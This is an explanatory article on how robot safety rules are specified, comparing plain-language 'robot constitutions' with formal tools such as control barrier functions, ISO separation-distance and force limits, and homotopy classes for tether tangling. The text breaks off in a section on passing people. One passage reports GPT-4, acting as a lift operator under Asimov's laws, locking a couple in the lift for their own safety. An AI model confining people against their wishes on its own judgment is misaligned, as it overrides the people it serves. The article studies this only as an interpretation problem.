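# Formal specifications and natural-language instructions for robots: what each can and cannot capture

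## Ways to tell a robot what it must not do

A specification for a robot is a statement that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. An engineer can write one in mathematics, as a region the arm must stay out of, a minimum distance to the nearest person, or a formula for the order in which events must happen. Anyone can write one in ordinary sentences, such as "don't spill hot water on the baby". Until a few years ago, machines could make little use of such sentences, and research on robot safety dealt mostly with collisions and other hazards close to the robot.

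The best-known rules for robots, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, are written in natural language. Asimov, a science-fiction writer, set them out in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, quoted two roboticists on why real robots did not follow the laws. Rodney Brooks of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said, "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." Daniel Wilson said the laws "are in English. How the heck do you program that?"

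Sixteen years later, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) returned to that question in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and concluded that the obstacle was gone. A large language model takes English as input, so a rule in English needs no programming. Someone can simply type it into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received a picture of a kitchen, a long list of rules and an instruction for a robot chef to walk out with the stove still on. The model flagged the instruction as a violation, citing a general rule about hazards from fire and electricity, and proposed turning the stove off first.

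In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to propose tasks for a fleet of real office robots. Its prompt included a "robot constitution", a list of plain-language behaviour rules that began with Asimov's laws. They removed the clause about inaction and put self-protection above obedience, because these robots needed protection from people's requests more than people needed protection from the robots. Ahn and colleagues noted that even a well-prompted model carries no guarantee of safety, so the robots also paused whenever the force on a joint passed a threshold, and each had a physical stop button. The same robots were therefore subject to both plain-language rules and a numerical limit. The force limit applied to contact with a wall as much as contact with a person, and the written rule about injury included no numerical threshold.

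### A kettle, a cable and a child

A home robot might carry a kettle of boiling water from the stove to the table, trailing its charging cable and passing a child on the way. Machines for this sort of work are coming to market. Merritt (2026) reported that the company 1X was taking preorders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid that can water plants, unload a dishwasher, and answer questions through a built-in language model.

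The *state* is the list of quantities that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment. Here it might contain the robot's joint angles, the kettle's position and tilt, the water temperature, the child's position and speed, and where the cable lies. The robot's designer chooses what goes on the list, and a rule about states cannot refer to a quantity that is missing from it. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that the robot passes through over time, say from when it grips the kettle to when it lets go.

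The *configuration space* is narrower because it describes only the robot's posture and leaves out, for example, the temperature of the water. Each point is one complete posture, so the space for an arm with seven joints has seven dimensions, one for each joint angle. The kitchen table takes up an irregular region of this space, made up of every posture in which some part of the arm would hit the table. A collision-free movement is a curve that stays out of that region.

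In these terms, a specification can be defined exactly as the set of acceptable trajectories. Often it is enough to specify a *safe set* $S$ of allowed states and require the state $x(t)$ to stay inside $S$ at every time $t$. "The kettle never tilts more than ten degrees" can be written this way. "Warn the child before lifting the kettle" cannot, because two robots can be in the same physical state when only one of them has given the warning. Checking that rule requires the history, or a state that includes a record of the warning.

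What actually moves the robot is its *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions. In many recent robots the policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The term dates from RT-2, a model of 2023 that expressed robot actions as text tokens, the units in which a language model produces its output. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

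$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's sense of its own posture. The output $A_t$ is a short run of future actions, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible run. A task ("bring the kettle") and a prohibition ("keep it away from the child") both enter through $\ell_t$. There is no separate place in the expression for a rule that the actions must satisfy, so if the prohibition has any effect, it is because training gave it one.

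Some robots that take instructions work differently. Kadam and Parsa mention two general models that Google introduced in October and November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running code. A speed limit can be a line in that code, where someone can find it.

### Physical and semantic safety

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines *physical safety* as the avoidance of an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. Unsafe states include collisions, falls, dropped objects and excessive force. Decades of methods in control theory and motion planning build on this idea. *Semantic safety* is the avoidance of harm that depends on what things are and on the context. The paper's examples are serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut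 blueberry to a one-year-old, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. Recognizing the danger of the blueberry requires knowing that the child will probably eat it, which cannot be determined from the geometry of a blueberry in a small hand.

They see two reasons why the mathematics of physical safety often falls short here. First, nobody has a good way to define a state that captures where things are, what they mean, and how both change over time. Second, there are too many common-sense constraints to write down one by one.

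There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of safety. Sinha and colleagues place them on a spectrum with two axes, how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. If the robot's elbow hits the child, the harm is immediate and hardly any context matters. If the robot carries the kettle close to the child, the danger depends on whether the water is boiling or cold. If it sets the kettle down at the edge of the table, on a cloth that hangs within the child's reach, the child could be scalded five minutes later even if every position, speed and force was within its limits.

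Where a hazard falls on that spectrum also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state includes the water's temperature, "no boiling kettle within a metre of the child" is an ordinary rule about unsafe physical states. Sermanet and colleagues give carrying a wine glass upright as an example of semantic safety, but a limit on the tilt angle covers it completely. The robot needs common sense only to know that the limit applies to this object and stops mattering when the glass is empty. Much of the apparent conflict between the two sorts of rule is about who, or what, supplies that knowledge. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods will eventually handle the whole range.

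A robot that can judge what an instruction means still needs physical limits. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that a safety check on text alone does not verify whether an action stays within the limits of the hardware and the surroundings, so a harmlessly worded instruction can still lead to a dangerous movement. "Carry the kettle to the table" is an example of such an instruction.

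### What makes a rule formal

Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give a formula for keeping a vehicle at a safe distance from an obstacle. With the kettle and the child in their places it becomes

$$\Box_{[0,\infty)}\ \mathrm{dist}(\mathit{kettle}, \mathit{child}) \ge d_{\min}.$$

The box comes from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. With this subscript, it means "at all times from now on". The rest of the formula compares two numbers. Given a trajectory, a value for $d_{\min}$ and a definition of $\mathrm{dist}$ (for instance, the shortest gap between any part of the kettle and any part of the child), the formula is either true or false, and everyone who calculates it correctly gets the same result.

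A rule is *formal* when a mathematical definition fixes its meaning. A formula has a vocabulary and a grammar, so calling such rules non-linguistic, as people sometimes do, is a bit loose. The word fits better for what the formula describes. A distance, a region of the floor or a class of paths is the same whether someone writes it in symbols or draws it on a plan. For example, Ahn and colleagues' robots received the bounding box of the area where they had to stay, so nobody had to interpret the word "area".

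The meaning of a natural-language instruction depends on how the reader interprets it. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, recalls a story in which a robot is told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". Because robots in these stories are much stronger than people, it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism. Traffic law also relies on words that need interpretation. Drivers owe one another "reasonable care", and a German rule on overtaking forbids them to endanger anyone coming up from behind. Sogokon and colleagues describe how researchers who formalised the German rule first had to define "endangered" precisely. The driving-technology company Mobileye likewise supplied its own definition of "reasonable care", and critics objected that its rules aim at not causing accidents rather than at avoiding them altogether. A formal specification settles what a rule means, but someone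 has to choose that meaning and may choose badly.

Language models can interpret the same rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from the published principles for Anthropic's model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. Some of those rules are extremely vague (one calls for a desire "solely for humanity's benefit"), and all of them concern conversation, so a plain rule about a kettle would probably cause less disagreement. Telling all the models to follow the same method of interpretation usually reduced disagreement on the five rules where it was greatest.

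Their other example is closer to robotics. In a text dialogue, GPT-4 played the operator of a lift under Asimov's Three Laws. A passenger told it that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When an unsuspecting couple later asked for the lobby, it locked them in the lift for their own safety. After being told that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there now risked doing more harm than good, although the wording of the laws had not changed.

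### Three questions for any rule

We can ask three questions about any rule proposed for the robot with the kettle, whatever form the rule takes: whether it can be expressed in that form, whether the robot can tell if it holds, and whether a person can check that it means what its author intended.

Roboticists have long questioned how to formalize a rule against harm. In an email published on the University of Memphis' *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked what it means to "come to harm" and how he was supposed to encode that in a digital computer. Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham added that forcibly restraining a child who is about to do something dangerous is good behaviour in a parent but might count as harm from a stranger. A robot able to hold a child back from a kettle would need a way to decide whether doing so was harm. Prohibitions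 are much easier to state in English. "Don't put the kettle where the child can get at it" is a complete rule, and someone with no technical training can write it.

An exact rule may do no better than a vague one if the robot cannot detect what the rule refers to. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College wrote in the same exchange that most robots could not look at a person and recognise a person, which he thought was the easiest concept the laws required. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, but a camera still cannot see a child crouching behind the table, so the distance formula, however precise, has no correct number to work with. The outcome depends on the labelling function, the rule (often a vision system) that decides which basic statements are true at a given moment. Singer mentions an extreme case from an Asimov story, in which the robots recognise only one group of people as human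 and so commit genocide while following the laws.

Sentences seem easier to check than formulas. Anyone in the household can read "keep the kettle away from the child" and object to it, whereas Sogokon and colleagues report that practitioners tend to find logical notation counter-intuitive. They also describe a project that used an automatic checking tool to verify a few rules of the air for an unmanned aircraft. The result was useful only if the formulas matched the intended meaning of the English rules and the mathematical model matched the real aircraft, and the tool could establish neither.

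People can understand a rule and still fail to predict what a robot will do with it. In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), the story that introduced the Three Laws, a robot on Mercury goes to fetch selenium and doesn't come back. As written, the laws require it to carry on, because obedience outranks self-preservation. But in this robot each law acts as a force of variable strength. Its makers had strengthened the Third Law, self-preservation, because the machine was expensive, and the engineer had given his order casually, which left the Second Law, obedience, weak. Danger increases towards the selenium pool, so the robot circles the pool at the distance where the two forces balance. The engineers know the laws by heart, but they work out what has gone wrong only after plotting the robot's positions on a map.

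## Rules stated as distances, speeds and forces

The robot in *Runaround* circles the selenium pool, staying at roughly the same distance from a danger. Rules about distance are the easiest to write in mathematics. They need a *metric*, a function $d$ that gives the distance between any two points of a space. This distance must be zero when the points coincide, positive otherwise, and the same in both directions. A detour must also never be shorter than the direct trip, so $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$.

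Many distance functions are proper metrics. A child on the far side of the kitchen table may be one metre away in a straight line and three metres away on foot. The straight-line distance suits an arm that reaches over the table, or hot water that splashes across it. Distances between postures are trickier, because the same change in angle can move different parts of the robot by different amounts. Turning the shoulder of a metre-long arm by 0.1 radian, about six degrees, moves the hand 10 cm, while turning the wrist by the same angle moves the tip of a 10 cm gripper only 1 cm. A metric on configuration space that just adds up joint angles treats the two movements as equal, so a rule meant to protect people should use distances in the room.

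The natural distance between two solid bodies is the gap between their nearest points. This is less useful to planning software once the bodies touch, because the gap stays at zero however deeply the modelled arm overlaps the modelled table. *Signed distance* equals the gap when the two are apart. When they overlap, it is negative, and its size is the length of the shortest movement that would separate them. The software can therefore distinguish a graze from a deep collision and find which direction would separate the two.

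### From "keep away" to an inequality

Once the household has chosen a minimum distance, say half a metre, "keep the kettle away from the child" becomes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{dist}(\mathit{kettle}, \mathit{child}) - 0.5 \ \ge\ 0,$$

with distances in metres. The safe set is the set of all states $x$ for which this holds. The function $h$ also measures how much room is left: it is 0.3 when the kettle is 0.8 m from the child, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.

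Some rules that don't sound like distances can also be stated as distances. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a two-legged robot that must put each foot on a stepping stone, where missing by a few centimetres means a bad fall. "Land on the stone" applies only at the end of the step. They replaced it with two inequalities that apply throughout the step and keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside a smaller one. The space between the circles meets the ground only at the stone. In simulation, the robot satisfied both inequalities and crossed the stones.

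### How fast the robot may approach

In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when a system that starts in a safe set will stay there. His condition applies only at the boundary, where $h = 0$. There, the rate of change $\dot h$ must not be negative, and $h$ must have a non-zero slope. A robot that satisfied only this condition could rush at the child at full speed, as long as it stopped instantly at half a metre. Some later methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, which is needlessly strict because the robot could then never move closer to the child, even from across the room.

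The condition that Ames and colleagues present lies between the two. The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if in every state the robot has some action for which

$$\dot h(x) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number, although any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$ can replace $\alpha h$. On the boundary, the right-hand side is zero and the condition is the same as Nagumo's. Away from the boundary, $h$ may decrease, but only at a rate proportional to $h$ or slower. The fastest decrease permitted is $\dot h = -\alpha h$, whose solution $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$ approaches zero without reaching it. If $h$ decreases more slowly than this, it stays further from zero.

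For the kettle, take $\alpha = 2$ per second, a child who stands still and a robot that approaches in a straight line at speed $v$. Then $\dot h = -v$. At 0.8 m from the child, $h = 0.3$, so $-v \ge -2 \times 0.3$ and the robot may approach at no more than 0.6 m/s. The limit falls to 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m and to zero at 0.5 m. If the child walks towards the kettle at 0.5 m/s from 0.8 m away, the robot may approach at no more than 0.1 m/s. If the child comes at 1 m/s from the same distance, the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s at least.

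The formula still applies when the robot is already closer than the limit allows. At 0.4 m from a motionless child, $h = -0.1$ and the robot must retreat at 0.2 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors can push a real robot past a limit that in theory it should never cross.

An engineer can add such a condition to a robot without redesigning its policy. A *safety filter* takes the action $k(x)$ that the policy proposes and replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition:

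$$u(x) = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - k(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

If the policy proposes to approach the child at 0.4 m/s from a distance of 0.8 m, the filter does not alter the command. If it instead proposes 1 m/s towards the child and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the child to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The filter works with any policy, including a VLA, because the calculation uses nothing from the policy except its output.

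The figure of 0.6 m/s assumes that the robot can choose its speed freely. Motors produce acceleration, though, and a robot with a full kettle should not brake hard. Say it can slow down by at most 0.5 m/s² without slopping the water. From 0.6 m/s it needs $v^2/2a = 0.36$ m to stop, and it has only 0.3 m. Ames and colleagues' remedy is to choose a fallback manoeuvre such as braking, work out where it would take the robot from each state, and define $h$ as the smallest clearance on the way. For straight-line braking that gives

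$$h = \mathrm{dist} - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

and the highest safe speed at 0.8 m drops to 0.55 m/s. The state now has to include the robot's speed as well as its position.

### States from which it is too late

When this new $h$ is negative, the robot may still be well outside the half-metre limit, but braking can no longer keep it there. *Reachability analysis* finds all such states. It starts from the states that break the rule and works backwards in small time steps. At each step it adds every state from which, whatever the robot does, it could enter the set collected so far in the next time step. When no more states can be added, the remaining states are those from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

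In one dimension, with a motionless child, the braking formula determines exactly whether the robot can avoid a collision. If the robot can also steer, the formula is too conservative, because a robot that cannot stop in time may still be able to swerve. Reachability analysis accounts for every possible manoeuvre, but on a grid the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With 100 values for each quantity, two quantities make 10,000 cells, the seven joint angles of an arm make $10^{14}$, and adding the seven joint speeds makes $10^{28}$.

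Ames and colleagues report a theorem about bounded safe sets with smooth boundaries. If any controller can keep the robot inside such a set, the function $h$ that defines the set satisfies the barrier condition. The condition therefore doesn't exclude any such set that a controller could enforce. The hard part is finding a set the robot can stay in.

The answer also depends on how fast the analyst assumes the child can move. If the assumed speed has no limit, no state in the kitchen is safe, and an analysis that assumes the child stays still gives no protection when the child moves. The analysis therefore needs a numerical estimate of how fast people move.

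### The separation distance in factories

Industrial safety standards state some requirements as numbers. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, covers robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) incorporated its requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the formulas for separation distance had moved into a binding annex.

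The central quantity is the *protective separation distance*. In the 2016 definitions, which the website Certifico reproduces, it is the shortest distance permitted between a person in the shared workspace and any hazardous moving part of the robot. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, write it as a sum of six terms:

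$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a ceiling-mounted UR10e arm with a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s², a walking speed of 1.6 m/s for the person and a minimum distance of 0.25 m. For a worked example, we assume that the arm moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s, so it stops 0.2 s after the brakes engage, and we use the 0.25 m for the last three terms together.

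| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | the person's walk while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.20) | 0.560 m |
| $S_r$ | the robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.15 | 0.075 m |
| $S_s$ | the robot's movement while braking | 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.050 m |
| $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and errors in the measured positions of person and robot | one allowance | 0.250 m |
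| $S_p$ | | sum | 0.935 m |

The person's walking accounts for three-fifths of the total. At 1 m/s the robot takes twice as long to stop, and the distance grows to 1.48 m.

The formula is exact, but some of its inputs are conventions. The 1.6 m/s is a worst-case walking speed from another standard, ISO 13855, and a running child may exceed it. Zhang and colleagues assumed 0.8 m/s because their workspace was small, which would shorten the distance in the table by 28 cm.

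People can check a rule stated as a distance or a speed with a tape measure and a stopwatch. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, worked with two factories where a laser scanner slows the robot as someone approaches and stops it when they enter a protective field. They modelled the slowdown as a straight line, partly because a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance tests. A large field permits a high speed, but people who are merely passing by keep stopping the robot. The researchers used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts, then replayed the recordings against different fields. For one robot they proposed reducing the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by 9% on average across the two sites. The camera only supplied advice, which a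 safety engineer reviewed, so a tracking error could not make the robot less safe. The companies were still reluctant to change a safety concept that had passed its tests, since every change requires a new risk assessment.

Parma and colleagues turned the separation rule into a control barrier function. Their $h$ is the smallest distance that will occur while the robot brakes, minus the 0.25 m, calculated using the person's measured acceleration. A conventional controller slows or stops the robot whenever the formula requires it, assuming that the person keeps walking towards the robot. In 15,000 seconds of simulated work, the conventional controller completed 41 laps of its task. One version of the barrier controller completed 994 but reached only 63% of the points on its route. The distance rule did not require the robot to stay on its path, so it dodged into the space where the person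 worked. Another version, which also limited how far the robot could stray and allowed it to slow down, completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points.

They conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but their own recordings include moments when $h$ was negative and the real arm was still moving towards the person, who had closed in faster than the arm could reverse. The theorem requires that some available action always satisfies the condition, and for a short time none did. They propose a larger minimum distance to allow for errors in estimating how people move. The software, which recalculated 500 times a second, also failed to finish in time in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, and then repeated its previous command.

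### Limits on force and pressure

Where people and robots work close together, a rule against all contact may be impractical. ISO 10218-2 also permits *power and force limiting*, which allows contact that stays below set limits. The 2016 definitions distinguish *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot can clamp part of the body against something, from *transient* contact, in which the person can recoil.

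DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists the values that the ISO specification adopted. For clamping, the force limit is 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the chest or hand and 220 on the thigh. Ten newtons is about the weight of a litre of water. Pressure limits range from 110 to 300 newtons per square centimetre across 29 points on the body. Both limits are twice as high for a free impact, except on the head and face, which the layout should keep out of the robot's reach. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition keeps the values in an annex that is formally only informative, while the main text now requires force and pressure to be measured.

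The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment described in DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. Researchers mapped the pain thresholds of 100 people by pressing a small, angular plunger against the body and noting when the pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of those thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had started to feel pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to stay below the mildest grade of injury.

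A limit on force becomes a limit on speed if we treat the body as a spring, an approach that *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. All the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}.$$

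Here $k$ is the stiffness of the body region, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and of that region. For a free impact on the chest, $F_{\max}$ is 280 N and DGUV gives a stiffness of 25 N/mm. If the effective masses are 10 kg for the arm and 40 kg for the chest, the arm may move at up to 0.63 m/s. Carrying a full kettle that adds 2 kg lowers this limit to 0.58 m/s.

None of these rules officially applies to the robot with the kettle. ISO 10218-2 is written on the assumption that the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes consumer products, healthcare and the lifting of people, and does not cover the hazards of dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. ISO also says that the risk depends on what the robot carries, contrasting a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues.

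### A knife, a patient and a hot kettle

If a padded forearm and a kitchen knife are both 30 cm from the same hand, $\mathrm{dist}$ has the same value for both, but they differ greatly on contact. A forearm pressing with 140 N over 20 cm² produces a pressure of 7 N/cm². A blade that touches 2 cm of skin along a strip a tenth of a millimetre wide has a contact area of 0.02 cm², so a push of only 10 N produces 500 N/cm², more than any clamping limit in the table. For padded surfaces, DGUV considers the force limit more important, because deep tissue can be harmed even when the pressure on the skin is low. Even the pressure limit is doubtful for a knife, since pain under a plunger does not predict when skin will split. ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery* sets a minimum contact area of 0.8 cm² for such evaluations, forty times the blade's contact area.

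The designer can fix most of this by including in the state which tool the robot is holding. The minimum distance can then be larger for the knife and measured from the blade instead of from the nearest part, so the robot can offer someone the handle while keeping the edge well away from them. But the designer also needs a list of sharp things, and it is easy to miss some, such as broken glasses and the lids of tins. No metric will identify those, so the labelling function has to.

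A separation rule can't be used for lifting a patient out of bed, because any minimum distance above zero forbids the task. The designer has to limit force instead, and two inequalities, one for enough support and one for not too much, are enough to define a safe set. The industrial limits are too low to serve as the upper bound. A person of 60 kg weighs about 590 N, but the clamping limits for the back and the thighs, 210 N and 220 N, add up to only 430 N. A sling that spreads the load would need its own limits. The moment before contact is easier to handle. In Zhang and colleagues' controller, a simulated damper resists any movement that brings hand and robot together, more strongly at close range, so they can come close only slowly.

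Force limits cannot capture whether the patient wants to be lifted. Two lifts can have identical positions and forces even though one patient has asked for help and the other has just said no. The designer can add a variable for consent and easily write a rule that forbids lifting unless it is true. But the variable's value depends on what the patient said and meant, which a force sensor cannot detect. Nor can it detect a broken hip, though a doctor could enter that information in advance.

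The kettle raises a different problem, which is how to combine quantities with different units. The braking formula converts speed into metres, but no such formula exists for temperature. Suppose the worst state is boiling water touching the child, and one kettle is boiling a metre away while another is at 40 °C and only 20 cm away. If the designer counts 10 degrees as one metre and combines the differences by Pythagoras' theorem, the boiling kettle is at distance 1.0 from the worst state and the warm one at 6.0, so the boiling kettle is rated more dangerous. If 100 degrees count as one metre, which also gives a valid metric, the distances are 1.0 and 0.63, and the warm kettle is rated more dangerous.

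Often the designer can avoid the comparison. ISO refers to a separate standard for hot surfaces, and a household rule can treat heat separately too. "No hot kettle within a metre of the child" means that the kettle must be far away or cool, which one can write as

$$\max\left\{\mathrm{dist} - 1,\ \frac{45 - T}{10}\right\} \ge 0$$

with $T$ in degrees Celsius and 45 degrees as the threshold for "hot". Changing the 10 to 100 leaves the safe set exactly as it was, because it does not affect which states make the expression negative. It does change the size of the margin. For the kettle at 40 °C the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, and anything that uses the margin, such as a safety filter or the robustness value of a temporal formula, will give different results.

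When the robot cannot satisfy every rule, it needs an exchange rate between them. If it stumbles, it may have to choose between swinging a boiling kettle to within 40 cm of the child and dropping it a metre away, where the water could splash the child. Estimates of the likely burns would help, if they existed for a child of that age. Without them, somebody has to decide in advance how many centimetres of distance should count as much as one degree of temperature.

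## Rules about which way a path goes around obstacles

Suppose the robot delivers the kettle and returns to exactly where it started, but passes the kitchen table on one side on the way out and on the other side on the way back. Its charging cable now runs around the table legs. The robot kept its distance from the child and stayed within its speed and force limits, but these rules would not have prevented the mistake because they don't restrict which way it goes around the table.

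*Topology* is the branch of mathematics that studies the properties a shape keeps when it stretches or bends without tearing. For paths through a room, these properties include which places are connected, where the holes are and which side of each hole a path runs on, but not length, clearance or speed. "Go back the way you came" and "don't walk between two people who are talking" are topological rules, since neither involves a quantity.

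### Homotopy classes

Picture a path as a rubber band lying on the floor, pinned at both ends. Two paths with the same ends belong to the same *homotopy class* if the band can slide from one to the other without crossing an obstacle. Battocletti, Boskos and De Schutter (2025), in *Efficient Computation of a Continuous Topological Model of the Configuration Space*, give the exact definition. Paths $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ from $a$ to $b$ are in the same class if there is a continuous function $H$ into the free space with

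$$H(s,0)=\gamma_1(s),\quad H(s,1)=\gamma_2(s),\quad H(0,t)=a,\quad H(1,t)=b.$$

Here $s$ is the position along the path and $t$ measures how far the deformation has progressed. A path to the left of the table and a path to the right are in different classes, and the average of the two goes through the table. There are infinitely many classes, because a path can circle the table any number of times before it goes on to the goal.

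The number of holes depends on what is moving. For a robot too tall to fit under the table, the table is one obstacle, but for a cable on the floor it is four, one per leg. The number of dimensions matters too. Ranganeni, Chintalapudi and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Footstep Planning Using Homotopy-Class Guidance*, point out that a sphere creates no separate classes in three dimensions, whereas a ring does, because a path can go through it or outside it. So if an arm can lift the kettle over the child's head, a path on the child's left can be deformed into one on the right. If another rule forbids the space above the child, the child is in effect a column from floor to ceiling, and left and right are different classes again.

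### Writing a path as a word

A computer can't try every possible deformation, so planners usually calculate a *signature*, a short word that identifies the class. In the version that Ranganeni and colleagues use, the planner picks a point inside each obstacle on the floor plan, with no two points on the same vertical line, and draws a ray from each point straight up the page. It then follows the path from start to end, writing $t_k$ whenever the path crosses ray $k$ from left to right and $\bar t_k$ whenever the path crosses it from right to left. Finally, it deletes adjacent pairs $t_k \bar t_k$ or $\bar t_k t_k$ until none remain. Two paths with the same endpoints are in the same class exactly when they have the same reduced word.

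Say obstacle 1 is a chair and obstacle 2 is the table. The robot crosses ray 1, carries on across ray 2, turns round and comes back across ray 2 to a goal between the two rays. The reduction is

$$t_1\, t_2\, \bar t_2 \;\to\; t_1,$$

which is the word for crossing ray 1 alone. The detour makes no difference because the rubber band can slide back from it freely. If the robot had come back on the other side of the table, below the point where ray 2 starts, it would not have crossed the ray again. The word would then be $t_1 t_2$, and the path would have gone around the table.

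The *winding number* of a closed path about obstacle $k$ is the net number of anticlockwise turns the path makes around that obstacle. With the rays pointing up the page, a left-to-right crossing $t_k$ is clockwise, so the winding number is the number of $\bar t_k$ in the path's word minus the number of $t_k$.

*Homology* is a coarser classification than homotopy. On a floor plan it keeps these net counts and ignores the order of the crossings. In the word $t_1 t_2 \bar t_1 \bar t_2$, each letter appears once forwards and once backwards, so both winding numbers are zero and the path has the same homology class as one that goes around nothing. But no two adjacent letters cancel, so a cable laid along this path around two table legs is caught, though lifting either leg would free it (without the letters for leg 2, the word is $t_1 \bar t_1$, which cancels). A rule against tangling that used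 only winding numbers would allow this cable.

### Keeping a cable untangled

"Don't tangle the cable" needs a definition before it can be a formal rule. Battocletti, Boskos and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Entanglement Definitions for Tethered Robots* and found no agreed definition. Some researchers count any contact between the cable and an obstacle as entanglement. Others mean contact between the cables of two robots, or a cable that loops around an obstacle. A formal rule can express the first definition using only distance, but looping is a topological property.

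The same group at Delft later built a planner for a robot that drags a slack cable of fixed length. In *Entanglement-Free Trajectory Planning for Tethered Mobile Robots with a Slack Tether*, Battocletti, Boskos and De Schutter (2026) tested it mostly with a topological definition of freedom from entanglement. If the straight line between any two points on the cable is clear, the piece of cable between them must be homotopic to that line, meaning it could be pulled straight without catching on anything.

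The planner defines a robot's configuration as its position and the signature of its cable. Two robots at the same charging point are in different configurations if one has its cable around the table. There are infinitely many possible signatures, but a cable of finite length can form only some of them. The planner divides the floor into triangles and works outwards from the anchor point, storing a separate copy of each triangle for every signature with which the cable can reach it. It drops the copies that would need too much cable or leave the cable entangled. For each signature, it checks only the shortest cable, because the researchers prove that if the shortest one is entangled, all the others are too. It then finds a route through the remaining triangles and calculates a movement that is in the same class and that the motors can carry out.

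The simulations used six square rooms, each 10 units wide, with between 1 and 15 obstacles. In the most cluttered room, a cable of 15 units could reach 9,004 triangles (counting the copies). The entanglement rule reduced these to 88, or about 1% of the area. The calculation took 57 seconds. An established method that lays a grid over the floor took nine minutes with a coarse grid and nearly three hours with a finer one. Planning a movement took 0.72 seconds on average, and the simulated cables stayed untangled.

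All the obstacles were stationary, and the researchers have not yet tried the planner on a physical robot. In a kitchen, the robot would also need to know the signature of its cable. It can work this out from its own movements as long as nobody else moves the cable. If a child picks up the cable and drops it on the other side of a chair, the signature changes even though the robot hasn't moved.

### Passing people on the expected side

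When two people meet in a corridor, they usually work out which side to pass on without discussing it. To give a robot this ability, *SHINE* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict which class of path a person would choose.

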